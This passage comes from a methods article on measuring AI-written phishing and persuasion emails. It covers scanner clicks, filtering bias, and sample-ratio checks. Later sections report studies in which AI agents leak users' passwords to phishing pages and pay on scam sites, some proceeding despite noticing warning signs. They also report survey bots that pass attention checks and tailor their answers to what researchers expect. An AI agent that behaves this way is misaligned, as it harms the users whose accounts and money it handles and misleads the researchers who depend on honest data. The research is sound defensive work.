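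Differences between groups of recipients also create dependence between human and automated clicks. Suppose half the recipients use a consumer mail service with no automated clicks, and 10% of them click. The other half, of whom 2% click, work for a bank whose scanner visits 40% of links. Overall, 6% of people click and software visits 20% of links, but the correction gives an estimate of 7% because the automated clicks are concentrated among people who rarely click. Correcting each group separately and then averaging gives the correct figure of 6%. Edwards and colleagues likewise advise letting the error rates vary with any characteristic that affects them.

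### Clustering by organisation

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that each recipient's clicks are independent, so they are too narrow when one gateway determines whether links are clicked for fifty recipients.

Suppose 2,000 recipients work for 20 employers, and the researchers assign 50 people at each employer to each arm. Each employer's email gateway has a 10% chance of opening every link in the AI's emails and, independently, a 10% chance of opening every link in the human writer's. In both arms, 8% of people click. The uplift is zero on average, but if one more gateway opens the AI's links than opens the human writer's, the measured uplift rises by 4.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap in the original test.

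Statisticians summarise this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of recipients per organisation in an arm, and ρ measures how similar results are within an organisation, from 0 (no more similar than those of unrelated recipients) to 1 (identical). In this example m is 50 and ρ is about 0.53, so the design effect is about 27. The arm's 1,000 recipients therefore provide roughly as much information as 37 independent ones. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the uplift, but the actual standard error is 8.8 points.

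Estimates of b have the same weakness, because a hundred unread mailboxes behind one gateway may amount to little more than a single observation of that gateway's behavior.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is about peer review, but it uses a method that suits this problem. The researchers estimated how often reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar points, using a classifier to judge similarity. To get a confidence interval, they drew 82 papers at random from their 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result from all the comparisons in those papers. Each time, they also redrew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, because these had been estimated from small samples, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

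In a field test, researchers would draw whole organisations instead of papers and redraw b for each arm. The resulting interval is unreliable when there are only a few organisations. If the test covers a single employer, researchers have no other organisations to draw, and they can't tell from the data how differently another employer's gateway would have treated the two arms.

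## How filtering can introduce a bias of its own

Random assignment balances the recipients, but the arms receive different messages, so software may click more often in one arm. Filtering out these automated clicks can also favour one arm, because the filter depends on what happened after the messages were sent.

### Why software may visit one arm more

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier work in which Gmail's filter, Proofpoint and the open-source filter SpamAssassin became substantially less accurate after a language model rephrased the emails. That work measured how the filters classified emails, not whether they opened links. But Microsoft's sandbox opens a link only if an earlier filter found the message or link suspicious, so AI text that looks harmless could draw fewer automated clicks than human text. The measured uplift from AI text would then be too small.

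The sender's domain could cause an error in the opposite direction. In the one case rasa.io described, automated clicks rose sharply after a switch to a new domain, so if the AI arm used a newer domain, the measured uplift would probably be too large.

Other differences between the arms are only plausible causes. A message with three links gives a scanner more to open than a message with one. A thousand emails sent within a minute may look more like an attack than the same thousand spread over a day. If one arm's emails go out in the morning and the other's in the afternoon, the security company may have updated its rules in between.

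Personalisation could lead scanners to visit AI-written messages either more or less often than human-written ones. A language model can write a different email for every recipient, while a human writer usually produces one template. A gateway might check the template once and reuse the verdict, but have to check each unique email separately. It might also recognise the template as bulk mail and scan every copy. There seems to be no published count of scanner visits to AI-written and human-written messages sent through the same gateway, so researchers can't assume they know the direction of the error.

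### A rule that reverses the result

A post-treatment variable is anything measured after the message was sent that the message may have affected. The time between delivery and click is one example, and many filters use it.

Suppose 8% of people in the human arm and 10% in the AI arm click, and software generates no clicks in either arm. The researchers don't know this, and as a precaution they discard every click made within 60 seconds of delivery. The AI's emails seem more urgent, so people who click on them do so sooner.

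| | Human arm | AI arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who click | 8.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 points |
| Share of those clicks within 60 seconds | 10% | 30% | |
| Click rate after the rule | 7.2% | 7.0% | −0.2 points |

The AI was more persuasive, and the filtered result has it slightly behind. If the rule had discarded 10% of the clicks in both arms, the uplift would have shrunk only to 1.8 points and the ratio between the arms would have stayed at 1.25. The damage comes from the difference in specificity, the share of human clicks that a filter keeps. With s1 and h1 as the specificity and human click rate in the AI arm, and s0 and h0 in the human arm, the sign flips when

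s1 / s0 < h0 / h1.

Here 0.70 / 0.90 is 0.78, just below 0.80. The break-even point is a fast share of 28% in the AI arm.

The same thing happened in an experiment on Microsoft's MSN homepage, described by Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) in *A Dirty Dozen*. The experiment increased the number of slides in a picture carousel from 12 to 16. The team expected people to use the page more, but the results showed a significant drop. The site's bot filter counted each visitor's distinct actions, and some people used the longer carousel so much that it classed them as bots. After the team adjusted the filter, the results showed a big increase.

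A filter can also fail by letting more bots through in one arm than in another, as eBay's did in the experiment with the slow website. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* reports that visitor counts in the affected country were about 11% out of balance. Other experiments in that country also gained visitors because they used the same filter.

A filtering rule based on later events can introduce bias if it sometimes removes human clicks. Some of these rules are safe. For example, discarding clicks logged before delivery removes no human clicks in either arm, provided the clocks agree.

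### Dropping a click, a recipient or an organisation

The 60-second rule discards clicks but keeps every recipient in the denominator, so a person whose click it discards counts as someone who didn't respond. Some researchers instead remove the recipient from the analysis entirely, which changes who is being compared.

The political scientists Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) studied this mistake in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. In their online experiment, all participants read a biography of a Colorado Supreme Court judge. For a random group, it added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. Participants then rated how likely they would be to keep her in office on a four-point scale. The endorsement lowered support by 0.21 points.

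The researchers then split the participants by how close they felt to the judge ideologically, which they had asked about after the biography. The endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 points among those who felt close to her and to lower it by 0.46 among the rest. Both estimates were statistically significant, but they were biased because the split had undone the random assignment. The endorsement had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close without reading about it.

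Montgomery and colleagues show that this kind of bias can be any size and go in either direction. They found the practice that causes it in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014.

Reports of suspicious emails could produce the same bias in a phishing test. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people, and 8% of them click the link. Another 20% report the email in the human arm, but only 5% do in the AI arm, and each report triggers an automated scan that visits the link. If the researchers remove every recipient whose link received an automated visit, this leaves 80 clickers among 800 people in the human arm (10.0%) and 80 among 950 in the AI arm (8.4%). The AI seems less persuasive because the filter removed more of the wary people from the human arm. If the researchers had deleted only the automated visits, they would have found a click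 rate of 8% in both arms.

Dropping a whole employer can be safer than dropping individual recipients. If the researchers assigned people individually within each employer, dropping an employer removes people from both arms, and those who remain are still comparable. If they assigned whole employers to arms, dropping an employer has the same problem as dropping individual recipients.

Even when people are assigned individually, the reason for dropping an employer can bias the result. Suppose that at ten employers 20% of people click on the AI's emails and 8% on the human writer's, while at ten others the rate is 8% for both. If every employer has the same number of people, the true uplift is 6 percentage points. Researchers who drop every employer with an AI click rate above 15%, because they assume software produced the clicks, will find an uplift of zero.

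### Exclusions based on facts fixed before assignment

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that, for a safe comparison within a subgroup, the variable that defines the subgroup must in general have the same value for each person whichever arm they are in. A recipient's mail provider meets this condition because it doesn't depend on which email they are sent. Researchers can therefore leave out all recipients behind a gateway known to open every link, or analyse Gmail users alone, without unbalancing the arms. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, a guide to faulty web experiments, likewise describes a bot filter as safe from this problem if it uses only facts that the assigned arm can't change.

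If a study includes only Gmail users, its results describe only them, and the employees of a heavily protected bank may respond quite differently.

The fact must also come from a record made before the test. Researchers can look up which company handles mail for each recipient's domain before they send anything. A recipient's mail program is harder to identify in advance, because researchers often learn it only when the recipient opens the message. Zhuo and colleagues identified it this way in their phishing test, so they had no mail program on record for anyone without a recorded open. Their three versions were nearly identical, so the version probably had little effect on who opened the email. In a test that compares AI and human subject lines, the people who open one version could differ a great deal from those who open the other.

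Measuring something before the treatment can also introduce bias, because asking people a question can change how they react to the treatment. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A survey about suspicious emails, sent a week before a phishing test, could easily have this effect. Looking up a recipient's mail provider avoids the problem because the recipient never knows about it. For facts that researchers can learn only by asking, Blackwell and colleagues derive bounds on how far the bias from asking before or after the treatment could move a result.

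### Blocked and undelivered messages

A mail system that rejects messages also filters the sample on a post-treatment variable, because whether a message gets through depends partly on its text, links and sender. The people who receive messages in the AI arm may therefore differ from those who receive them in the human arm.

Suppose each arm has 1,000 recipients. Half work for a strict employer, where 4% of people click on any phishing email that reaches them, and half work for a lenient one, where 16% do. The human and AI writers are equally persuasive, but the strict employer's gateway rejects all of the human's emails and none of the AI's.

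| | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Clickers at the strict employer | 0 (500 rejected) | 20 of 500 |
| Clickers at the lenient employer | 80 of 500 | 80 of 500 |
| Click rate, of messages sent | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Click rate, of messages delivered | 16.0% | 10.0% |

The AI is 2 points ahead of the human writer among messages sent. It is 6 points behind among messages delivered, because its average there includes the cautious staff of the strict employer. Neither figure measures persuasion alone, but the first is a fair and useful estimate of the effect of choosing the AI over the human writer when the mail system can reject messages from either. The second doesn't estimate any comparable effect. A comparison within the lenient employer correctly shows that the two writers were equally persuasive there.

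When researchers measure the effect of the whole attempt, a rejected message counts as no response, because the recipient never saw it. When they ask how people would have responded if every message had arrived, the outcome for a rejected message is missing, and they can only bound it. Montgomery and colleagues pass on a standard recommendation to fill in such missing outcomes with the most extreme values possible. In the original invented test, mail systems rejected 40 of the AI's emails and 200 of the human writer's. If none of the 40 recipients would have clicked and all of the 200 would have, the uplift is −16 points. In the opposite case it is +8. This range is too wide to be of much practical use, but it shows how much an analysis of delivered messages assumes about the rejected ones.

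A message counted as delivered may have gone to a junk folder or quarantine. Researchers often can't see this, so when they divide by the number of delivered messages, they may still be counting many people who had no real chance to read one.

Any rate can be misread in the same way if the message can change its denominator. In another MSN experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues describe, moving a block of links higher up the page cut its click rate by 40%, even though clicks rose by 74%, because users saw the block three times as often. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend reporting the numerator and denominator separately.

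Email researchers are often tempted to analyze only the people who responded, which can bias a comparison because the email itself can affect who responds. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which White and colleagues emailed election officials under Latino and non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the answers were, even though the two groups of officials who answered had been selected differently. A phishing test can avoid this problem by comparing the share of all recipients who enter a password, rather than the share of clickers who do.

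Records can also go missing after a person has clicked. Gupchup, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2018), in *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss*, warn that losing data during upload or processing can skew an experiment. When Skype tested a new way of delivering notifications to iPhones, call statistics changed, although the team had expected no effect on them. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, the new notifications kept the app awake a few seconds longer, which gave it time to upload records that it would otherwise have lost. They advise checking one set of records against a more reliable one. In a phishing test, the employer's gateway log could show clicks that the network blocked before they reached the researchers' server.

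### What a sample ratio check can catch

Companies that run many web experiments check for unbalanced exclusions by looking for a sample ratio mismatch, which is a difference between the planned split of users and the split in the data. If the plan was an even split but the data contain far more users from one arm, something probably removed users unevenly after assignment. Fabijan, Gupchup and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, call this mismatch one of the most useful signs of data problems.

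Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a chi-square test that compares the observed counts with the planned ones. If chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 0.05% of the time, the system withholds the results until someone finds the cause. About 6% of the company's experiments fail this check. The carousel experiment was one of them, and its failure led the team to the faulty bot filter.

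In the original invented test, the counts of delivered messages also fail the check, with 960 in the AI arm and 800 in the human arm. Chance would produce a gap this large about 0.01% of the time. By Microsoft's rule, nobody should interpret the click rate of delivered messages until they know why the mail systems rejected so many of the human writer's emails.

The check does not detect the effect of the 60-second rule. Even if the researchers removed the affected recipients altogether, 992 people would remain in the human arm and 970 in the AI arm. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 62% of the time. The rule reverses the result but barely changes the ratio of the arm sizes, because most recipients never click and so stay in the data.

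An email test therefore needs the same check on the clicks that the filter removed. The filter discarded the clicks of 8 people in the human arm and 30 in the AI arm, and chance would produce a difference that large only about 0.03% of the time. The cause is unclear from these counts alone. Software may have visited the AI arm more often, in which case the filter worked correctly.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that the filter introduced no bias. Suppose scanners had also visited 22 other recipients in the human arm within a minute of delivery, and none in the AI arm. The rule would then have removed 30 clickers from each arm, but only 8 of those in the human arm would have been people, compared with all 30 in the AI arm. Montgomery and colleagues make the general point that a balance test can't rule out post-treatment bias, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that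 there is none. Even when the rule removes the same number of people from each arm, the people removed from one arm may differ from those removed from the other.

### When unfiltered data are worse

Even so, Microsoft's experimenters would still want researchers to filter out robots. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) lists ignoring robots among the pitfalls. *Online Experiments* (Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker, 2010) reports that robots commonly account for 15 to 30% of page views on a large search engine or portal. One robot presented itself as an ordinary browser and clicked 600,000 times in a month. When the measure is average clicks per user, a robot like that can swamp the effect of the change being tested.

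Kohavi and colleagues add that robots distort yes-or-no measures least, since even the busiest robot counts as only one user. A click rate is a yes-or-no measure, but their point applies only partly to email. A robot usually appears on a website as a separate visitor, but in an email test it acts under the recipient's identifier, so one gateway can make hundreds of recipients appear to have clicked.

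Whether to filter then depends on which error is larger. The table again uses the 60-second rule, which discards 2.2 points more human clicks from the AI arm than from the human arm. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the rule catches 90% of automated clicks and that software adds clickers only among people who wouldn't have clicked themselves. The true uplift is 2.0 points throughout.

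| Software adds to the human arm | Software adds to the AI arm | Unfiltered uplift | Filtered uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 points | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| 1 point | 6 points | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 points | 1 point | −1.0 | −0.5 |

When software visits both arms equally, the unfiltered result is correct and filtering introduces an error. When software adds 5 points more to the AI arm than to the human arm, the filtered result is 1.7 points too low and the unfiltered result is 5 points too high. In the last row, both results have the wrong sign, and the filtered one is slightly closer to the true value. With these numbers, filtering gives the smaller error once the software's extra contribution exceeds 2 points in the AI arm or about 2.4 points in the human arm.

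Filtering can also be worthwhile when software visits both arms equally but often. If software opened 80% of the links in each arm, a true uplift of 2 points would appear as 0.4, and the test would need a far larger sample to detect it. A filter that caught nearly all of those visits but wrongly removed a tenth of the human clicks in each arm would leave an uplift of about 1.8 points.

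## Which outcomes show that a person responded

Researchers can rely less on filters if they count outcomes that software rarely produces. A link scanner will open the accounts clerk's link, but it doesn't have her password and won't phone a charity to donate. The table roughly orders possible outcomes from easiest to hardest for software to produce.

| Outcome | Software that can produce it | How common it is | What it shows if a person did it |
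|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Mail apps and proxies that load images, scanners | Often a third of recipients | The message was on their screen |
| Click | Link scanners, sandboxes, chat previews | About 1% for newsletters, often over 10% for simulated phishing | They wanted to see the page |
| Time on page | Sandboxes that keep a page open | No more common than clicks | They may have read the page |
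| Form submission | Crawlers that imitate users | A fraction of clicks | They did what the page asked |
| Credentials entered | AI agents with saved passwords | A few per cent in phishing tests | They trusted the page with a secret |
| Relevant reply | AI email assistants | Rare, unless answering is their job | They read the message and took it up |
| Answer to a follow-up question | AI survey tools | Depends on who answers surveys | What they remember or believe |
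| Phone call or payment | AI agents with payment details, automated callers | Usually very rare | They accepted a cost |
| Change of view, measured later by another channel | Almost none, if the interview is in person | A small average shift | The message changed their mind |

Time on page is limited evidence that a person responded. In the university phishing programme that Hydari and colleagues studied, a click opened a training page, and the platform recorded how long it stayed open. The researchers called a click "engaged" if the page was open for 20 to 290 seconds, and "disengaged" if it was open for ten seconds or less or timed out at 300. An engaged click raised the chance of clicking on the next phishing email by 8.0 percentage points, and a disengaged one by 6.9. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly training page with no penalty emboldens the people who read it. Automated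 scanners could also contribute to the gap. If they made some of the shortest visits, the disengaged group would include employees who hadn't clicked, which could lower its figure.

Some security crawlers fill in forms, so a form submission alone doesn't show that a person responded. It is stronger evidence if researchers check what the visitor entered. A crawler has to make up a username, while the clerk types her own, so the server can compare the entry with the username stored for k7f3q and discard the password unread. This check fails if the page fills in her username, because a crawler that presses the button will then submit the right one. Some people recognise the page as fake and type in nonsense, which is a response but would be no use to an attacker.

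Replies need a similar check, because mail systems send out-of-office notices for messages nobody has read. A reply that names the invoice is better evidence that a person read the message. It doesn't necessarily show persuasion, since someone who doubts the message may also reply to ask, "Is this really from you?" Reply rates depend on the recipients. The election officials in the experiment that Coppock discussed answered about two-thirds of the emails, but answering the public was part of their job.

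### Cleaner outcomes and smaller counts

Most outcomes that software seldom produces are also rare among people. Hydari and colleagues analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees in 17 campaigns between June 2016 and February 2020. The table shows how the rates fell, and how many recipients each arm of a test would need for an 80% chance of detecting an AI that raised the rate by half.

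| Outcome | Rate | Per 1,000 emails | Recipients needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 35.15% | 352 | about 120 |
| Click | 12.47% | 125 | about 530 |
| Credentials entered | 2.99% | 30 | about 2,500 |

Only some campaigns tracked opens, and only some asked for credentials. Dividing 2.99 by 12.47 doesn't give the share of clickers who entered a password, because the two rates cover different sets of emails.

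These rates don't show how much of the activity was automated. The paper's main text describes no step for removing scanner visits, so software may account for some of the opens and clicks. The fall from 35% to 3% could reflect people losing interest, software dropping out, or both. Apple's automatic image loading can't have inflated the opens, because it began after the last campaign.

The employees also reported 5.62% of the emails as suspicious. Software is unlikely to press a report button, so a report is good evidence that a person responded, though one who was not fooled by the message. Comparing reports between the arms would therefore be a useful check on a difference in clicks.

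Whether the cleaner outcome is worth the larger sample depends on the kind of error researchers expect. Suppose software never enters credentials and visits the same share of links in both arms. A click test would then need fewer recipients than the credentials test to detect a real difference, as long as software visited less than about 37% of the links.

If software visits one arm more than another, a larger sample can't correct the resulting error in a click test. Counting submitted credentials is much safer, provided that software doesn't fill in the form.

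The calculation also assumes that the AI raises every rate by half. A better email may bring more people to the login page without making that page more convincing, especially if both arms use the same page. The AI would then raise the credentials rate by less than half, and the test would need even more recipients.

Tests that measure payments or phone calls need even larger samples. If 0.3% of the human arm paid and the AI raised that rate by half, to 0.45%, the test would need about 26,000 recipients per arm to detect the difference.

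Researchers count responses for the other outcomes, but they measure a change of view as an average. Suppose a political email reaches everyone in one arm, 10% of them read it, and it moves those readers by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The arm's average then moves by only half a point. If people's views typically vary by about 25 points around the average, detecting that shift against an arm that got no email takes about 39,000 completed interviews per arm. Interviewing only the people who clicked would be cheaper but would reintroduce post-treatment bias.

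### Surveys that software can answer

Online questionnaires are a much cheaper way to ask recipients what they think, but software can now answer them too. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income and education. It pauses as if reading, moves the mouse, and types its answers one key at a time with occasional mistakes. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer, meant to catch people who aren't reading. When one question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

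Westwood also found that the program could infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it. In a persuasion study, such a program could report a change of mind because the questionnaire implied that one was expected. These answers could create a false effect, rather than hiding a real one as random answers would.

Completing a survey doesn't require a large commercial model. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three small, freely available models on a single computer. All three passed the attention checks on both question pages of a test survey in every run. The page's code helped them by specifying what kind of answer each field accepted.

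These experiments show what software can do but don't measure how often it does it, an objection Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) raise in *Reply to Westwood*. They distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain an account on a survey platform with no human involvement. In their view, Westwood demonstrated the second kind, and the third would also have to get past identity checks and monitoring across many surveys. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise the company. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

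Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) made the best measurement so far of AI agents answering online surveys, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed and people almost never did. One looked for inhuman typing, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% at Prolific to 41.0% at a CloudResearch service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

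Some of those failures were probably people who looked up or pasted their answers. The tests also never detected an agent that an expert had built with full knowledge of them, but that agent took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that the suspect answers could change a result. Participants rated how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the respondents who failed the tests, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer statistically significantly different from the in-person average. People who use AI for surveys would be expected to answer this question differently from others, so the shift on other topics may be smaller.

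Other estimates also differ greatly by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in mid-2025 and looked mainly for pasted text. They suspected AI help in 8% of responses on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. A preprint covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool.

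None of these rates applies directly to a follow-up questionnaire in a field test. Survey platforms pay people who sign up, so those people have a reason to automate the work. In a field test, the researchers choose the recipients beforehand. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the threat from AI is substantially greater when it can opt into a sample than when researchers have already identified the participant, and it is close to zero in face-to-face interviews. An employee who gets a questionnaire from her employer may still ask a chatbot to write her answers, but each response probably corresponds to one real employee.

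### When an assistant follows the link for its user

Now suppose the clerk uses an AI agent that can read her inbox, operate her browser and fill in her saved passwords. The agent opens the phishing link and enters her real username and password. The username passes the check, and the test software records that she fell for the email.

She may have read the email, believed it, and told the agent to sign in. Or she may have told the agent that morning to deal with her inbox, and never seen the email at all. The log could be identical in both cases, although the message persuaded her in only one of them. (If she had merely asked the agent whether the email was genuine, it might have opened the link to check, leaving a click but no password.)

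Recent tests show that agents give away passwords in both situations. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models account details for fictional services and exposed them to phishing pages in a closed environment. When the user supplied the link and asked the agent to sign in, the models leaked information in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases. When the user only asked the agent to sort an inbox, every model leaked less often, but none stopped entirely. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while the small open model Qwen3.5-9B still leaked in 40.1% of cases.

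When the user worded the sign-in request cautiously instead of neutrally, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell by 50.5 percentage points, but the model also completed far fewer genuine sign-ins. An agent's response therefore depends partly on its user's attitude, even when the user never sees the message.

Agents also fall for scams that ask for money. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built working copies of 363 scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. The agents completed the harmful step on 11% to 35% of the sites, depending on which of six models they ran on. They were more likely to make a payment than to hand over credentials or wallet details, so when agents are involved, a payment may be weaker evidence of a person than a submitted password.

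Failing to recognise the scam explained only some of the agents' mistakes. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether a site was a scam, the models recognised 88% to 100% of the scam sites. During a task, however, some agents noted suspicious terms and went ahead anyway, at times treating the user's request as permission. One agent sent a $150 deposit to a private owner even though the site stated that the money wouldn't count towards the rental.

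The wording of an email can affect agents as well as people. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, found that six email agents complied with none of the phishing emails from older public collections, but some complied often with emails adapted to the agents. The study scored the actions the agents chose and the replies they drafted, without carrying them out. In a field test, agents could therefore respond more to one arm than to the other, and not necessarily to the arm that people find more persuasive.

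All three studies took place in artificial settings, and their rates don't measure what share of responses in a field test comes from agents. That share also depends on how many recipients use an agent and what they allow it to do.

### A human response, noise or a separate outcome

Arguably, the agent's visit is the clerk's own response, because she chose the agent, gave it her passwords and set its instructions. If she read the email and told the agent to sign in, the agent was only a tool, much like her browser. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* defines agent traffic as automated behaviour that acts on a person's behalf, usually in real time and often with someone waiting for the result. Discarding all such visits would discard real decisions. But this argument covers only messages she knew about, since an instruction to sort the inbox isn't a response to an email that hadn't yet arrived.

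A persuasion test concerns what a message does to a person's mind, which is a reason to treat the agent's visit as noise. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an agent can fluently answer a survey about shampoo without ever having used it. Similarly, an agent can act on an urgent email without anyone having felt the urgency. If the AI-written emails work better on agents, counting those visits would credit the AI with persuading people who never read the emails. But an attacker can use the clerk's password no matter how he got it, so treating the visit as noise would hide a real security failure.

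Reporting agents separately avoids both errors. For example, suppose each arm has 1,000 recipients and the researchers know how each password reached the page.

| Who entered the password | AI arm | Human arm |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient | 30 | 28 |
| An agent that the recipient told to sign in after reading the email | 5 | 4 |
| An agent acting without the recipient's knowledge | 25 | 10 |
| All passwords obtained | 60 | 42 |

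For a test of persuasion, the first two rows matter, and the AI's advantage is 0.3 percentage points. For a test of how many accounts an attacker could compromise, the last row matters, and the advantage is 1.8 points. Treating every agent as noise gives 0.2 points, which is close to the right answer for persuasion here but would be far off if most recipients told an agent to act for them.

A persuasion test should keep recipients in the denominator even if their agents handled the email without showing it to them. These recipients had no chance to be persuaded, but the email's wording may have affected whether the agent passed it on.

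The advertising industry has also begun to separate these visitors, though mainly to decide whether to let them in rather than whether to count them. In May 2026, IAB Tech Lab released guidance on managing bots and crawlers for public comment. TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases Guidance for Managing AI Crawlers and Bots* (2026) describes the guidance as covering access by "non-human agents, including AI systems", which classes the clerk's assistant as non-human. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab opens bot management guidance for public comment* (2026) reports that the guidance sets out a range of controls between open access and blocking. One contributor to the guidance described AI agents as increasingly serving as "proxies for consumers".

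An IAB Australia framework that draws on this guidance puts live AI agents in a separate category from search crawlers, training crawlers and unidentified traffic. The framework advises publishers to restrict these agents on ad-funded pages and brands to admit them to product pages, according to PPC Land's *IAB Australia forces every crawler into one of four verdicts*. An agent reading a page doesn't see an ad as a person would, but it may still buy the product. The same visitor's value can therefore depend on the purpose, as in the phishing test.

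A separate count is accurate only if researchers can recognise agents, and many agents look like ordinary browsers. Asking whether AI is being used may help. When Xu and Malkin asked browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity to take their survey in February 2026, Google's refused every time. The other two completed 63 surveys and disclosed AI use in 61. A page shown after the password form could ask about AI use and whether the user had read the email. The answers would come from commercial agents under simple instructions, and a user who wanted to hide the agent could tell it to lie.

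## Designing a test that can separate people from software

Submitted passwords and relevant replies are better evidence of a human response than clicks, but they are much rarer, so most email tests will probably keep counting clicks. Researchers can still get a usable estimate of uplift from clicks if they minimize differences between the arms that could affect how software handles the messages, then measure whether software still handled the arms differently. Most of this work happens before the first message is sent.

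### Recording mail providers and assigning the arms

The first step is to find out which security software screens each recipient's email. There may be two layers. *Unfiltered* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes organisations that direct incoming mail to a filtering service such as Proofpoint or Barracuda, which passes it to a host such as Gmail or Microsoft. About 15 to 17% of the American university and popular .com domains examined in the study used one of 15 leading filtering services.

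A domain's MX record, a public entry that names the server accepting its mail, usually reveals the first layer. Finding the host behind a filter takes more work. For Microsoft customers, Rao and colleagues looked for a public record that Microsoft creates for each domain it hosts, then checked that the domain also authorised Microsoft to send its mail. Berezin, who analysed ten years of mail records, warns that some Mimecast and Proofpoint customers use their own server names and so appear to run their own servers. Asking the IT department is easier if the employer is cooperating.

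Researchers then assign people at random within each combination of filter and host. For example, if 600 recipients are behind Proofpoint and Microsoft, a computer randomly puts 300 in each arm. Rozema and Davis (2025) similarly balanced their groups by department in *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, which tested training on 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. A phishing test can balance on department as well as filter and host, provided each combination still has enough people.

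### Keeping everything but the writing the same

All arms should use the same sending domains, the same number and format of links, and the same landing page. A security company that blocks a shared domain because of one arm's emails will also block the other arms' emails. It is safer to use several domains and split each arm's messages evenly among them, so that losing one domain affects all arms equally.

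*Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) warns that bulk mail can hit a receiving server's rate limit and that servers may retry a delivery for several days. If the researchers sent all the AI's emails first, the limit would mainly delay the human writer's emails. Sending in random order spreads the delays over both arms. The researchers should also wait several days before counting deliveries and expect to sort some failure notices by hand.

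Both writers need the same brief. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed ten simulated phishing emails sent to staff at a large American hospital system. An email about an Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, and one about vacation policy got 30.8%. If the AI happened to write about vacations and the human about passwords, the topic could easily swamp any difference in skill. (Researchers who want to test the AI's choice of topic can leave it free, but should then say that this is part of what they measured.)

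Ho and colleagues also calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, or 2,693 after allowing for three comparisons. An AI persuasion test needs more people per group if researchers expect a smaller difference or many automated clicks.

### Whether to exempt the messages from scanning

The simplest way to reduce automated clicks is allowlisting, which exempts the test messages from blocking and scanning. Microsoft's *Configure the advanced delivery policy for third-party phishing simulations* explains how to do this for its business email. An administrator enters the domains and network addresses that will send the test, and a message must match one of each. Microsoft's filters then take no action on the message, and Safe Links doesn't block its link or open it in a sandbox when someone clicks. Microsoft also doesn't open the link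 if a recipient reports the message with Microsoft's own button.

That exemption covers a lot of scanning, but malware filtering stays on, and the exemption doesn't apply to another company's gateway or the antivirus program on a recipient's laptop. A reply to SudyK (2023), in *Microsoft Attack Simulation Test generating false positive clicks when user forward email*, points out that a forwarded copy is an ordinary email and suggests a mail rule that diverts forwarded copies to a quarantine or shared mailbox.

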